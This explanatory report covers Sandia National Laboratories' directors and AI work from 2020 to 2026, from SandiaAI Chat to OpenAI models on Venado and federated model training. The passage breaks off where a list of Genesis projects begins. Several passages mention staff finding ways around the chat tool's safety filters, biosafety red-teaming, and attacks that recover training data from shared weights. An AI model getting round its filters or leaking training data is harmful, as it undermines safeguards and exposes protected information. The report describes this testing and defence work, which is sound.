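# Sandia National Laboratories under James Peery and Laura McGill: its directors, AI leaders and AI work, 2020 to 2026

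## What Sandia does and who leads its AI work

Sandia National Laboratories is a United States government engineering laboratory with headquarters in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and a second main site in Livermore, California. It engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons and is responsible for making each weapon work as a whole. It is one of three research laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy (DOE) that maintains the nuclear stockpile. The other two, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design the nuclear explosives. James Peery directed Sandia from 1 January 2020 to the end of April 2025, and Laura McGill has directed it since 1 May 2025. In those years Sandia gave its staff an internal AI chat tool, joined a shared programme that uses OpenAI's models, and appointed its first chief AI officer.

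### Mission, budget and staff

Sandia grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, and has existed in its present form since 1949. Its central task is systems integration. A nuclear weapon combines an explosive package from one of the design laboratories with electronics, switches, sensors and mechanical parts from many other places, and it has to fly on a military bomber or missile. Parts that pass their own tests can still fail in combination, and Sandia is responsible for making them work together. According to Beherec in *New Labs Director Laura McGill discusses future with workforce, media*, McGill put this role at the centre of her plans when she first addressed staff and press as director.

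Sandia also works on problems beyond the nuclear stockpile. Jennifer Gaudioso, a Sandia employee who testified to Congress about AI, gave three examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024): a material later used to remove radioactive contamination from wastewater at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, robots that can reach trapped miners, and radiation-resistant electronics for the Galileo spacecraft.

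In the fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025, Sandia National Laboratories took in $5,767.5 million, of which 64.8% went to nuclear deterrence. Global security, the next largest portfolio, received 14.4%, and national security programmes received 12.6%. The NNSA supplied about $3.8 billion of the total and the rest of the DOE about $0.4 billion. Another $1.6 billion came from outside the department, including $1.36 billion from the Department of Defense. Much of what Sandia builds, whether or not it involves AI, is therefore for customers who have a say in what gets built.

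The best public totals for later years come from a watchdog group, Nuclear Watch New Mexico. Its *Sandia National Laboratories FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* (2026) puts Sandia's funding at $5.2 billion for fiscal 2025 and $4.8 billion for fiscal 2026, a drop of about 8%, with a request of $5.6 billion for fiscal 2027. The group adds an estimate for outside work to the DOE money, and its 2025 total is more than half a billion dollars below what Sandia reports having received. Comparing the group's 2026 figure with Sandia's 2025 figure would therefore make the drop look twice as large.

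Sandia employed 16,320 people on 30 September 2025, with 12,915 of them in Albuquerque and 1,744 in Livermore. Sandia National Laboratories' *By the Numbers* (2024) put the count a year earlier at 16,915, so the laboratory shrank by about 600 people in the year it changed directors. In the breakdown by discipline in its *By the Numbers* (2026), engineering fields still make up the majority at 61%, with computing at 19% and cybersecurity at 8%.

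### Who decides what

The government owns Sandia, and the NNSA contracts out its management. Since May 2017 the contractor has been National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (NTESS), a wholly owned subsidiary of the industrial company Honeywell. Authority runs from the Secretary of Energy to the NNSA, through the contract to the NTESS Board of Managers, and from the board to the director, who is an NTESS executive. The board's chair, Rich DeGraff, is a Honeywell executive and spoke for the company in Sandia National Laboratories' announcement of the succession, *National security leader Laura J. McGill named next director of Sandia Labs*. The NNSA also has a field office for Sandia, which Daryl Hauck managed in September 2025.

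Within those limits, the director and senior managers can set priorities, direct some research money, make appointments and write internal rules, and they do all four for AI. For fiscal 2026 the senior leadership team made AI a separate investment area, as Tina Nenoff, who leads AI strategy across the laboratory, told Sandia Lab News for *What Sandians are saying about the future of AI at work* (2026). The DOE lets its laboratories spend part of their funds on research they choose themselves, called Laboratory Directed Research and Development. This money, together with NNSA funds, pays for Sandia National Laboratories' *BANYAN*, an institute that connects the laboratory's generative AI projects. Sandia's managers also appoint the chief AI officer. For internal rules, Sandia has an AI Board of Directors, a management body separate from the NTESS board that oversees the director. According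 to Sandia National Laboratories' *AI and Computing*, the AI board provides a vision, goals and governance for AI across the whole laboratory.

Sandia's director does not set national policy. The Genesis Mission, the DOE programme to speed up research with AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories' data, began with an order that President Trump signed on 24 November 2025. Sandia's managers could decide whom to assign to it and which projects to propose, but they had little say in whether the laboratory took part. The director has even less control over weapons policy. The president and Congress decide what weapons the country has, and only the president can authorise their use. A director can advise them on these decisions and tell them whether a weapon will work.

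### Always when authorised, never otherwise

On 14 May 2025, two weeks into the job, McGill said that a nuclear weapon should work when the president authorises it and "never under any other circumstances" (Buntz, *Efficiency first*, 2025). These two requirements are in tension because every extra lock makes an unauthorised detonation less likely but adds a part that might fail and prevent an authorised one.

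Ordinary good performance falls far short of this standard. Suppose a weapon contains a switch that must distinguish a genuine order from anything that might resemble one, such as a short circuit, a lightning strike or a forged code. If each switch is right 99% of the time and the stockpile's switches meet 1,000 false signals over its life, they will accept about ten. If the signals are independent, the chance that the switches reject all 1,000 is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or roughly 1 in 23,000. To reduce the chance of even one false acceptance to one in a million, the switches could err only about once in a billion signals.

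The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a problem with using accuracy as a measure. If one genuine order were added to the 1,000 false signals, a switch that refused everything would be right 99.9% of the time and still be useless, because it would refuse the genuine order. One overall score therefore cannot express McGill's standard. An engineer has to state the two kinds of error separately and set a limit on each.

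Testing alone cannot settle the matter either, because claiming an error rate below one in a billion with 95% confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure. Some of the evidence has to come from how the device works, for example from a barrier that physically blocks the current until a particular coded signal moves it. Engineers use the word assurance for all the evidence that a system will do what its users require, and nothing else, under the conditions it will meet in use. Evidence from how a system works is hard to get for AI based on neural networks, because a network's behaviour comes from a very large number of learned values and seldom from a mechanism that anyone can inspect in this way. In the remarks that Buntz reports, McGill applied the standard to weapons. She did not say that an AI tool must meet it, and it would be absurd to require it of a tool that drafts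 documents. It is harder to decide how close an AI system may come to decisions that do fall under the standard.

### The stockpile letter

Each year Sandia's director must sign a stockpile assessment letter. It summarises the reliability of each weapon system in the stockpile, within Sandia's area of responsibility, and gives updates on the programmes to modernise them. McGill signed her first on 22 September 2025. The letter goes to the Secretary of Energy and eventually to the president and Congress. The directors of Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore also submit letters, as does the commander of US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces.

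Sandia Lab News (2025) described the year of work behind the signature. At least one weapon of each type goes through the Pantex Plant in Amarillo, Texas, where engineers and scientists inspect components, examine material samples and run non-nuclear tests. Sandia has also been expanding tests that combine several stresses, because hardware reacts differently when the stresses are combined. A machine that McGill called the superfuge applies acceleration, spin, vibration and shock at the same time, which gives engineers better data for checking their computer models. Three independent teams then make their own assessments, to catch what the main teams may have missed.

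McGill said afterwards that she was "absolutely confident in the stockpile". That remark and the description of the process both come from Sandia's in-house newspaper, so this is the laboratory's account of its own rigour. Still, it matters for any claim of assurance that a named person signs, that the evidence includes physical tests as well as simulation, and that people outside the main teams can raise objections. Anyone proposing to rely on AI in comparable work could reasonably expect the same demands.

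### The two directors

Peery's background is in scientific computing. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *James S. Peery*, he holds a doctorate in nuclear engineering from Texas A&M University and joined Sandia in 1990, where he developed simulation software for computers with many processors working in parallel. He shared the 2002 Gordon Bell Award, a leading supercomputing prize, as part of the team behind Sandia's Salinas code. From 2002 to 2007 he held senior posts at Los Alamos, in its weapons programme and in the NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme, which is meant to let the laboratories rely on simulation and experiment instead of nuclear test explosions. He then returned to Sandia, where he ran its computing research centre, its Information Systems Analysis Center from April 2010 to March 2015, and then its defence systems division until April 2017. He was leading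 national security research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee when he became Sandia's director on 1 January 2020.

Peery announced his retirement in October 2024 but stayed until the end of April 2025, so he was director for five years and four months. Salem (2024) reported the announcement under the headline *James Peery retires from lab director position at Sandia*, which reads as though he had already left. This is probably why some accounts end his term in 2024, and it may be why the Albuquerque Journal later credited him with "nearly five years" as director.

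McGill's background is in building weapons for the armed forces. She studied aeronautical and astronautical engineering at the University of Washington, took a master's degree in aerospace systems at West Coast University, and spent more than 30 years in the defence industry before Sandia. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Laura McGill*, she was chief engineer at the missile maker Raytheon for a $2 billion portfolio that included the Tomahawk cruise missile. She then became vice president of engineering, in charge of 7,800 engineers and scientists, and later deputy vice president of a merged business with about 15,000. The National Academy of Engineering inducted her in 2019, and she was president of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics from 2022 to 2024. She joined Sandia in January 2021 as deputy director for nuclear deterrence and chief technology officer, which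 put her in charge of the stockpile work and emerging technologies for most of Peery's term. She held both posts until she became the laboratory's 17th director on 1 May 2025.

### The people responsible for AI

Several people share responsibility for AI at Sandia, and until 2026 none of them had a title for that role. The most senior is Doug Kothe, the chief research officer. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Douglas Kothe*, he directed the DOE's Exascale Computing Project before he arrived in June 2023. That project was part of the effort to build and use computers that perform a billion billion calculations a second. He is the only AI leader on the Sandia National Laboratories list of top managers for 2026. The list is short, so Gaudioso's absence from it does not mean she has left.

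Kevin Dixon directs the Applied Information Sciences center, which applies AI, statistics and the study of human performance to national security decisions, according to the Council on Competitiveness' *Dr. Kevin Dixon*. The Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia Labs is ‘well positioned’ for Trump’s Genesis Mission* reports that he also leads Sandia's part of the Genesis Mission. Siva Rajamanickam, a computer scientist who joined Sandia in 2010, speaks for the BANYAN institute. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Siva Rajamanickam PhD* lists him as co-lead for the Genesis platform's computing infrastructure across 17 laboratories. In May, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) listed both men on the programme's technical leadership team, along with a third Sandian, Dana Grisham, who works on data.

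Rob Leland, the first chief AI officer, has been at the laboratory since 1990. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia appoints new vice president of science and technology* announced his earlier appointment as vice president for science and technology and chief technology officer. He later ran Sandia's climate security centre, according to Georgia Tech's *Robert Leland*. His new job is to see that the laboratory adopts AI quickly and responsibly. Sandia's AI news page lists his new appointment above the selection of Genesis projects, which Horwath reported on 23 July in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026), so he was probably appointed after late July 2026.

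| Person or body | Post or role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Doug Kothe | Chief research officer; associate director for advanced science and technology | Since June 2023; in post in 2026 |
| Jennifer Gaudioso | Testified for Sandia on AI before Congress's Joint Economic Committee | 4 June 2024 |
| Kevin Dixon | Director, Applied Information Sciences center; leads Sandia's Genesis work | On the Genesis leadership team in May 2026 |
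| Siva Rajamanickam | Senior computer scientist; BANYAN institute; national co-lead for Genesis infrastructure | At Sandia since 2010; in these roles in 2026 |
| Tina Nenoff | AI strategy lead for the laboratory | In post in February 2026 |
| Dan Turner | Lead for AI in nuclear deterrence | In post in February 2026 |
| Rob Leland | First chief AI officer | Appointed 2026, probably after late July |
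| AI Board of Directors | Internal body for AI goals and governance | Active before fiscal 2026 and in February 2026 |

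## AI at Sandia under James Peery, January 2020 to April 2025

AI was already part of Sandia's research plans when Peery became director. NTESS had started a new laboratory strategy in 2017, and Steve Younger, Peery's predecessor, asked one of the strategy teams for a few research themes that could strengthen national security over the next 20 to 30 years. Herrera, who led the team, described AI and autonomy as a separate track with its own research agenda, meant as a near-term example (Herrera 2020). A 2019 white paper called on Sandia to check the quality of its AI research, coordinate it across the lab and keep applied projects from crowding out foundational work. By March 2020, the call for internally funded computing research for fiscal 2021 included these ideas.

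### Peery's priorities and his few words on AI

In his first message to staff, Peery told meetings in New Mexico and California that the country was in an innovation race, above all with China, that bureaucracy was slowing research and that fear of failure worried him (Sandia Lab News, *Peery’s vision for Labs’ future*). His six priorities for his first three months included the schedule of the W80-4 warhead, pay and benefits, and a senior appointment, but none concerned AI. Associated Press (2020) reported that he also spoke publicly of a "race for innovation" on 15 January.

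His later record on AI is sparse, with no known testimony to Congress on the subject. The slides for *Faster Together, Accelerating the S&T Community to the Speed of Innovation* (Peery, 2022) cover hypersonic flight tests, digital engineering and faster qualification of weapon parts, but not AI. In slides for New Mexico legislators, Peery (2023) listed AI as one of six emerging technologies, along with quantum computing and baggage screening. He may have said more about AI aloud on both occasions. *Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that at a conference in early 2024 Peery discussed staff turnover and a decaying microelectronics plant.

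Peery's fullest known statement on AI is three sentences long and appears in Sandia Lab News' *Transformational capabilities demonstrated by Sandia at AI Expo* (2024), an article about a Washington exhibition where ten national laboratories shared a booth. He counted AI among the breakthroughs that have transformed civilisation in the past century, said that "wielding it with integrity for the good of our country is paramount", and added that there was no time to waste. He did not say what integrity would require, or what Sandia should do when it conflicted with speed.

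At a town hall on 6 September, probably in 2023, Peery announced two goals for Sandia, to "accelerate innovation" and to "lead in modern engineering". Sandia Lab News' *Sandia chases two big new goals* listed combining physics-based simulation with AI and machine learning, to reduce physical testing, among the modern engineering methods. Most teams were to use modern methods by fiscal 2026, and all teams by fiscal 2029.

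Cutting back on tests means relying more on the model that replaces them. A machine-learning model trained on vibration tests at ordinary temperatures may predict well there and badly in extreme cold, and its output may look equally certain in both cases. Erin Acquesta, who works on AI security at Sandia, addressed this problem at the exhibition. She uses a framework called the Predictive Capability Maturity Model to collect evidence on how far engineers can trust a simulation, find the gaps and present both to the decision-makers. She told Sandia Lab News that the NNSA laboratories had worked on the credibility of simulations for 30 years and that Sandia was leading the effort to define it for machine learning. Peery is not on record as having made such evidence a condition of his own goal.

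### Gaudioso's case to Congress

Sandia's most detailed public argument about AI in these years was Jennifer Gaudioso's testimony to the Joint Economic Committee on 4 June 2024. Gaudioso directed Sandia's computing research centre and sat on the laboratory's AI Board of Directors. The committee's chairman, Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, was already sympathetic. He had tried Sandia's demonstrations at the exhibition a month earlier and promised to keep his state's laboratories "front and center" in AI.

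She argued that commercial language models learn mostly from the internet, whereas the DOE holds scientific data and employs the people who produced it and know how to prepare it for training. She compared a chemistry model to a student intern who knows all the world's trusted chemistry (transcribed in Miller, 2024, *Joint Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth*). Most of the DOE's science data is public, she said, but Sandia also has data from designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic re-entry bodies. It could use that data to train closed models and shorten its design cycles.

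Gaudioso wrote in her testimony that Sandia chooses AI research based on its own technical strengths, the needs of the NNSA and other agencies, and whether industry is unlikely to supply the tool. Her examples included software that recognises radar targets and a project called Materials Learning Algorithms, in which Sandia and a German research centre used machine learning to speed up calculations of material properties. That project won an R&D 100 award, a prize for new technology, in 2023.

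Senator Amy Klobuchar asked the witnesses about regulating AI according to risk. Gaudioso agreed that a risk framework mattered but said research into what makes a model trustworthy was still at an early stage. She said scientists need to know when a model's answer stays within the bounds of its data and where it is reliable. She also said policy should take account of what the technical work can support at any given time.

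She was more hopeful about hallucination, language models' tendency to produce plausible falsehoods. In Miller's transcript she proposed constraining models with physics, chemistry and scientific data. Such constraints can rule out some errors, such as a predicted reaction that creates energy from nothing. But a wrong melting point may break no physical law, so someone still has to compare the prediction with a measurement.

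Gaudioso described two initiatives that would need support and invited the members of Congress to discuss how to work together, but she did not ask for a specific law or sum of money. One initiative was Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, which the DOE had announced in May. Under it, the laboratories would train and test large models, build computing platforms with companies and prepare data for training. The other was a planned New Mexico AI Consortium of Sandia, Los Alamos, the state's universities and industrial partners.

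### From supercomputing to AI

Gaudioso also argued that Sandia's history in computing gave it a solid foundation for leading in AI. By her account, Sandia developed the first massively parallel supercomputer in 1990 and Red Storm in 2006, and its Astra machine showed that the kind of processors found in smartphones could do large scientific calculations. Some of this experience applies to AI, because training a large model also requires dividing one calculation among many processors and keeping them supplied with data.

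Her newest example supports the argument less strongly. Sandia Lab News' *Science at the speed of AI* (2024) repeated her report that the three weapons laboratories and the chip company Cerebras Systems had run a molecular dynamics calculation 179 times faster than the world's leading supercomputer. The calculation worked out the motion of atoms from the forces between them and involved no learning from data. Cerebras sells its chip for AI, but the laboratories used it for simulation. Sandia National Laboratories later put the gain over current supercomputers at 750 times, again for molecular dynamics. It also reported that its El Dorado machine ranked 20th on the Top500 list, which ranks computers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations.

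Gaudioso told the committee that she had used Sandia's internal chat engine to make her written testimony less technical. The engine used a model from OpenAI, so Sandia was a customer for general language models rather than a rival to the companies that build them, despite its history in supercomputing. The record indicates that Sandia is well placed to build specialised models from data that companies do not have, and to test them against experiments. This fits the factors Sandia uses to choose its research.

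### SandiaAI Chat

The chat engine was the most widely used AI project of Peery's term. Staff had been asking for something like ChatGPT, and there were concerns about sensitive data. Mike Vigil, the project manager, told the Albuquerque Journal (*'A private ChatGPT-like system'*) that the laboratory's leaders heard the requests and asked his team to build a private version with Microsoft. He spoke elsewhere of "a directive from the top of the Labs". Peery presumably consented to it, although Vigil did not name him.

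The team began meeting in late October 2023 and opened the tool to staff in early May 2024. According to Sandia Lab News (2025), development took 27 working days and six months of testing followed. Little more than six months passed between the first meeting and the opening to staff, so some of the testing must have overlapped with development. Sandia says it was the first site in the nuclear weapons complex to give its staff such a tool. OpenAI's agreement with the three weapons laboratories came in January 2025.

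SandiaAI Chat uses a separate instance of ChatGPT's model, which runs in a part of Microsoft's Azure cloud set aside for Sandia. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*, Microsoft and OpenAI receive neither the questions nor the answers, and the model does not learn from earlier questions. Staff can therefore enter some kinds of sensitive unclassified information. Questions typed into the public ChatGPT, by contrast, go to OpenAI, which may use them to train later models, depending on the account and its settings.

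This privacy depends on Microsoft's computers and on how Sandia has set up its part of them. An official outside the laboratory, at the NNSA's field office, approved the system within two weeks of receiving a document that listed all the tests. The team also followed the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework for finding and managing AI risks. Sandia's cybersecurity staff found a few ways around the filters that block dangerous requests and reported them to Microsoft. By the time of Sandia's account, every request that the filters had flagged for abuse had been a false alarm.

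Sandia Lab News reported that by October 2025 the tool had attracted more than 15,200 individual users, averaged 5,600 users a week and received nearly 4 million queries since its launch. If that weekly average held throughout, each active user asked about ten questions a week, so most people used the tool only lightly. Evidence of its value is mostly anecdotal. Brian Sims, the technical lead, said, for example, that it had made his annual performance form the easiest he had ever done. Sandia's managers also used it to refine the text of the *Laboratory Directed Research and Development 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

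Keeping a model separate protects users' questions but does not make its answers more accurate. Ingrid Magoffe, a human resources specialist, asked the tool to sort more than 400 comments from a staff workshop into themes. She wrote in Sandia Lab News that it saved her effort, but that in one case it duplicated several comments under a theme and skewed the analysis. She caught the error by checking, but Vigil doubted that everyone would check, saying, "Most people believe what generative AI tells them, and that's bad."

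The team released a file upload feature to the whole laboratory in August 2025. Stefan Domino, a fluid dynamics expert, tests it by asking questions that the model cannot answer from its training, uploading the missing information and asking again. He compares the answers to see how well the model uses a document, and he has also learned how misleading documents can corrupt its answers. In October 2025 the team was working on letting researchers' own programs access the model directly and planned to test whether it could read images. The team was already testing a search of Sandia's internal documents that links each answer to the official policy, which makes the answer easier to check.

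### A trillion parameters and a biosafety test

Sandia's work with Cerebras eventually included AI. In December 2024, Sandia announced that the two had demonstrated training a model with one trillion parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns, on a single Cerebras CS-3 system. The main difficulty in training a model of that size is memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter, or 16 terabytes in all, which would fill 200 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Engineers normally divide the model among many such chips and manage the traffic between them. Cerebras makes one very large chip from a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into many small ones.

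The demonstration is good evidence that one system can hold and update a model of this size. It is weaker evidence that the system can produce useful AI, because a model becomes capable only after long training on a great deal of data. Sandia announced no test of what the trained model could do.

The second project concerned misuse. A National Security Memorandum of October 2024 requested tests of AI models for biological risks, and a joint team from Sandia and Lawrence Livermore carried out a pilot with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Department of Commerce. The team used red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Weapons laboratories are a sensible choice for this work because few AI companies have the expertise to judge whether an answer would really help someone do harm. Sandia reported that the team performed the pilot successfully,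 but this does not show whether the model was safe.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The third project addressed the problem that Magoffe had run into. On 7 February 2025 a Sandia team filed for a patent on methods that use knowledge graphs to supply language models with trusted information and to check their answers automatically. A knowledge graph is a store of facts in which each entry links two things by a named relation. Sandia said it did the work because language models are prone to producing incorrect information, which makes them hard to use for decisions with severe consequences.

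To illustrate such a check, suppose a graph records that a pump seal called S-12 is made of silicone and has a maximum temperature of 200 °C. An engineer asks whether the seal will work in a pump that runs at 220 °C, and the model answers, "Yes, S-12 is silicone and withstands 250 °C." The checking software splits this answer into two claims and checks each against the graph. The material matches, but the temperature does not. The software can then warn the engineer or send the recorded temperature back to the model to generate a new answer.

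Suppose the pump runs at 180 °C and carries fuel that makes silicone swell. The model generates the answer that S-12 is suitable because it is silicone and withstands 200 °C. Both facts match the graph, but the conclusion is wrong because nobody entered the fuel's effect on silicone into the graph. The check can also fail if the graph is out of date or the software misreads the model's sentence.

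Because the graph has gaps, the software must either keep or discard the statements it cannot check. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements, 100 of them false, and an error-free graph lets the software check 80% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. The software catches 80 false statements. If it keeps the statements it cannot check, 920 remain and 20 of them are false, an error rate of about 2%. If it discards them, no false statements remain, but 180 true ones are lost. Keeping them may be good enough for drafting a report. Discarding them is safer for a decision about a weapon component, but someone would then have to look up the missing facts by other means.

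Other laboratories have tried similar methods. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations with Knowledge Graphs*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) studied LinkQ, an open-source tool that forces a language model to query a knowledge graph for facts while it answers a question. Cyber operations are one intended use. According to Sandia, a project called PARADIGM in its BANYAN institute is studying whether a reasoning engine that contains experts' knowledge can make generative models more trustworthy. The patent filing is not evidence that the method is accurate, because patent examiners mainly assess whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious. To show that the method is reliable enough for Sandia's own work, the team would have to publish how many false answers it accepts and how many true ones it rejects.

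## Shared AI programmes with OpenAI, the NNSA and the Energy Department, 2025 to 2026

On 30 January 2025, three months before Peery retired, OpenAI announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Sandia shares Venado with Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Sandia's staff already had an OpenAI model in SandiaAI Chat, but that model runs in Microsoft's cloud and is for unclassified work. Venado belongs to the government, which could move it to a classified network.

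### OpenAI's models on Venado

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) named mostly civilian uses, such as basic science, treating disease, energy and protecting the power grid. The company also named nuclear security, which it described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. It promised "careful and selective review" of these uses, and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. It did not say who would settle a disagreement between OpenAI and a laboratory about a use, or whether the company could withdraw the model.

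Axios reported in *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* that OpenAI announced the deal at a Washington meeting with members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration, and presented it as part of an effort to work with that administration. The same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said that Venado would move to a classified network, where all three laboratories would share it.

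The move was complete by 28 August 2025, when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model. The laboratory listed studies of plutonium ageing and guardrails against biological threats among the machine's future uses. Ageing studies help engineers judge whether the plutonium in existing weapons will still behave as intended after decades of radioactive decay. That work is part of maintaining the stockpile, which OpenAI's January description of nuclear security did not clearly cover.

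The arrangement was still in place on 18 December 2025, when OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) described Venado as a shared resource running the company's reasoning models, without naming them. OpenAI also announced a memorandum of understanding with the DOE, which lets the two discuss later agreements on specific projects, including work for the Genesis Mission. In July, NNSA (2026) announced plans for two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision.

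Little is public about Sandia's own use of the models. NNSA (2025) named Sandia among the laboratories that the partnership would help, but the launch statement quoted only officials from Los Alamos, the NNSA, OpenAI and the chip company Nvidia. The clearest sign of use comes from an interview with two Sandia employees in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. The article lists "OpenAI Version 3", probably o3, among the tools behind Aires Tide, a flight-test vehicle, but does not explain what the engineers used it for. Sandia has published user numbers for SandiaAI Chat, but apparently none for its staff's work on Venado.

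### Objections to the partnership

Kenny Evans, a science and technology researcher at Rice University, told the Albuquerque Journal in January 2026 that it can be dangerous to think about AI only in terms of economic and national security. He asked what the United States would lose by not cooperating with its competitors, and said the country's scientific relationship with China had been immensely fruitful. Evans was discussing the Genesis Mission, not OpenAI's agreement, but his objection also applies to Venado. Venado supported research on materials, disease and the power grid in its first year. It is now on a classified network, where only people with clearances can use it, and much of their work will stay secret.

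A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that nuclear security was so important that the company should support it, with selective review and advice from researchers with security clearances. This answers fears of misuse better than it answers Evans's point about what scientists lose when research is closed. Los Alamos partly answered that point in August 2025, when it said it planned another AI machine, dedicated to basic science, for 2026.

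Customers who want fewer limits may also put pressure on OpenAI's promise of review. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", a request revealed by a freedom of information lawsuit. The weapons laboratories did not make that request, but they have a legitimate reason to want something similar. A metallurgist at Los Alamos may need to know how to shape plutonium, which a public chatbot should refuse to explain. If a laboratory has such refusals removed, safety depends on who can log in, what they may use the model for and whether anyone checks. OpenAI's cleared researchers could help check, but the company did not describe how in either announcement.

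### One model from three laboratories' data

Gaudioso had suggested to Congress that Sandia could train closed models on its own weapons data. Siva Rajamanickam said in *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, 2025) that commercial language models, which lack such data, often fall short on questions about the NNSA's work. But the three weapons laboratories find some of their data hard to share even with each other.

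Sandia led a project to get around this with federated learning, which trains one model on data held in several places without bringing the data together. The NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme paid for it. By December 2025 the three laboratories had a prototype, which they named Chandler after an Arizona city roughly in the middle of them. Their computing executives had also signed a memorandum with rules for managing the data and exchanging the model's weights.

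*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes the training, which started with versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models, that have 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A server at Sandia sends each laboratory the same weights. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own documents, which stay where they are, and returns the new weights through an encrypted connection. The server averages the three sets of weights and sends out the result for the next round.

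The team first had to solve a memory problem, because the server must hold several copies of the model at once. Carlson put one copy of the largest version at about 130 gigabytes. That is consistent with two bytes per parameter, whereas the 32-bit numbers Carlson mentions would need about 280 gigabytes. The developers of the training software reduced the memory needed, partly by streaming the weights from files.

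The server can average the results in more than one way. Imagine three sites with 100, 300 and 600 records, which propose changing one of the model's weights by 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. A weighted average counts each proposal in proportion to the number of records behind it:

(100 × 2.0 + 300 × 1.0 + 600 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.8

If the weight started at 5.0, it is now 5.8. A simple average would have changed it by about 1.17, because the smallest site would have had as much influence as the largest. Weighting by records gives every record equal influence, so a large collection of routine reports can outweigh a small collection of rare and valuable ones.

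The prototype averaged the laboratories' model weights, and Carlson wrote that the team used federated averaging for the larger models. The standard method counts each site's model in proportion to its data, but neither Carlson nor Sandia Lab News said whether the team did this. Doing so would have made almost no difference in the main test, because each site had about a third of the data. It would matter for the laboratories' own records, which Carlson described as unevenly balanced.

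For that test the team used about 2 billion tokens, or word fragments, from scientific preprints posted since January 2024, after Llama's training data ended. The preprints were public, so the team could also train a model on all of them in one place for comparison. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 45 hours in one place, 15 hours on Sandia's third of the data alone and 28 hours by the federated method. Three equally fast sites working in parallel without delay would have needed about 15 hours, so the exchanges, the job queues and differences between machines probably account for the other 13. Carlson listed two machines at Sandia and one at Livermore for these runs, so the times may not include any traffic with Los Alamos. The federated run with 70 billion parameters was still in progress.

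*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reported that the workflow now runs on larger classified machines, including Livermore's El Capitan, and that the laboratories have used it to train models on their own data, not just public papers. The published results cover speed and memory, but not whether the shared model gives better answers than a model trained at one laboratory. The paper also describes a separate project on four other DOE supercomputers, where each site trained on different chemistry tasks and the shared model predicted test data better than any single site's model.

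According to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, the project aims to develop models for nuclear deterrence and significantly shorten weapon modernisation programmes, which take more than a decade. To show progress towards these aims, the laboratories would have to measure the model's effect on a real engineering task, for example by comparing how quickly and correctly a team solves a design problem with and without it.

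### What a shared model can reveal

Sandia described its federated models as keeping NNSA data secure in *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (Sandia Lab News, 2026). The documents stay at each site, but training on them changes the model's weights in ways that depend on their contents. If only one laboratory's records connect a certain alloy with a certain part, training there makes the model more likely to name the alloy when given a description of the part. Anyone who can compare the weights before and after training can look for such changes.

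Researchers have reconstructed training examples from the updates that sites send. They can also test whether a particular record was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model predicts it with unusual confidence. A user without access to the weights may still learn some of the training data, because a model can memorise a passage and repeat it when given the opening words.

Averaging hides little when only three sites take part. In the example with 1,000 records, the two smaller sites know the shared change of 0.8 and their own proposals. Together they can multiply 0.8 by 1,000, subtract their own contributions of 200 and 300, and divide the remaining 300 by 600 to get 0.5, the change the third site proposed. The server can see each site's weights directly, because it receives them before averaging, unless the sites encrypt them in a way that reveals only the total.

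One defence, differential privacy, limits the effect of any single record and adds random noise to the updates, which can make the model less accurate. Kotevska and colleagues wrote that researchers had shown improved versions only in controlled settings, and that methods for measuring leakage from shared weights had not been validated for models of this size. For now the laboratories rely on security controls and on reviews before any release. Those reviews are easier to justify while the model stays on secure machines among cleared staff, where a leak would probably reach a colleague who had no need to know. The reviews would have to be much stricter if the laboratories gave the model to contractors or put it on an unclassified network.

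### Sandia's part in the Genesis Mission

In January 2026 Kevin Dixon, who led Sandia's Genesis work, told the Albuquerque Journal that his team was producing deliverables for the DOE every quarter. The newspaper could not report how much money Sandia had received. By July, Sandia's *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others* identified Jennifer Gaudioso, who was still director of the laboratory's computing research centre, as its Genesis programme manager. Sandia did not say whether she had replaced Dixon or was managing the programme alongside him.

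The DOE announced its first Genesis projects on 22 July, in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The six that Sandia leads are mostly about energy and earth science:

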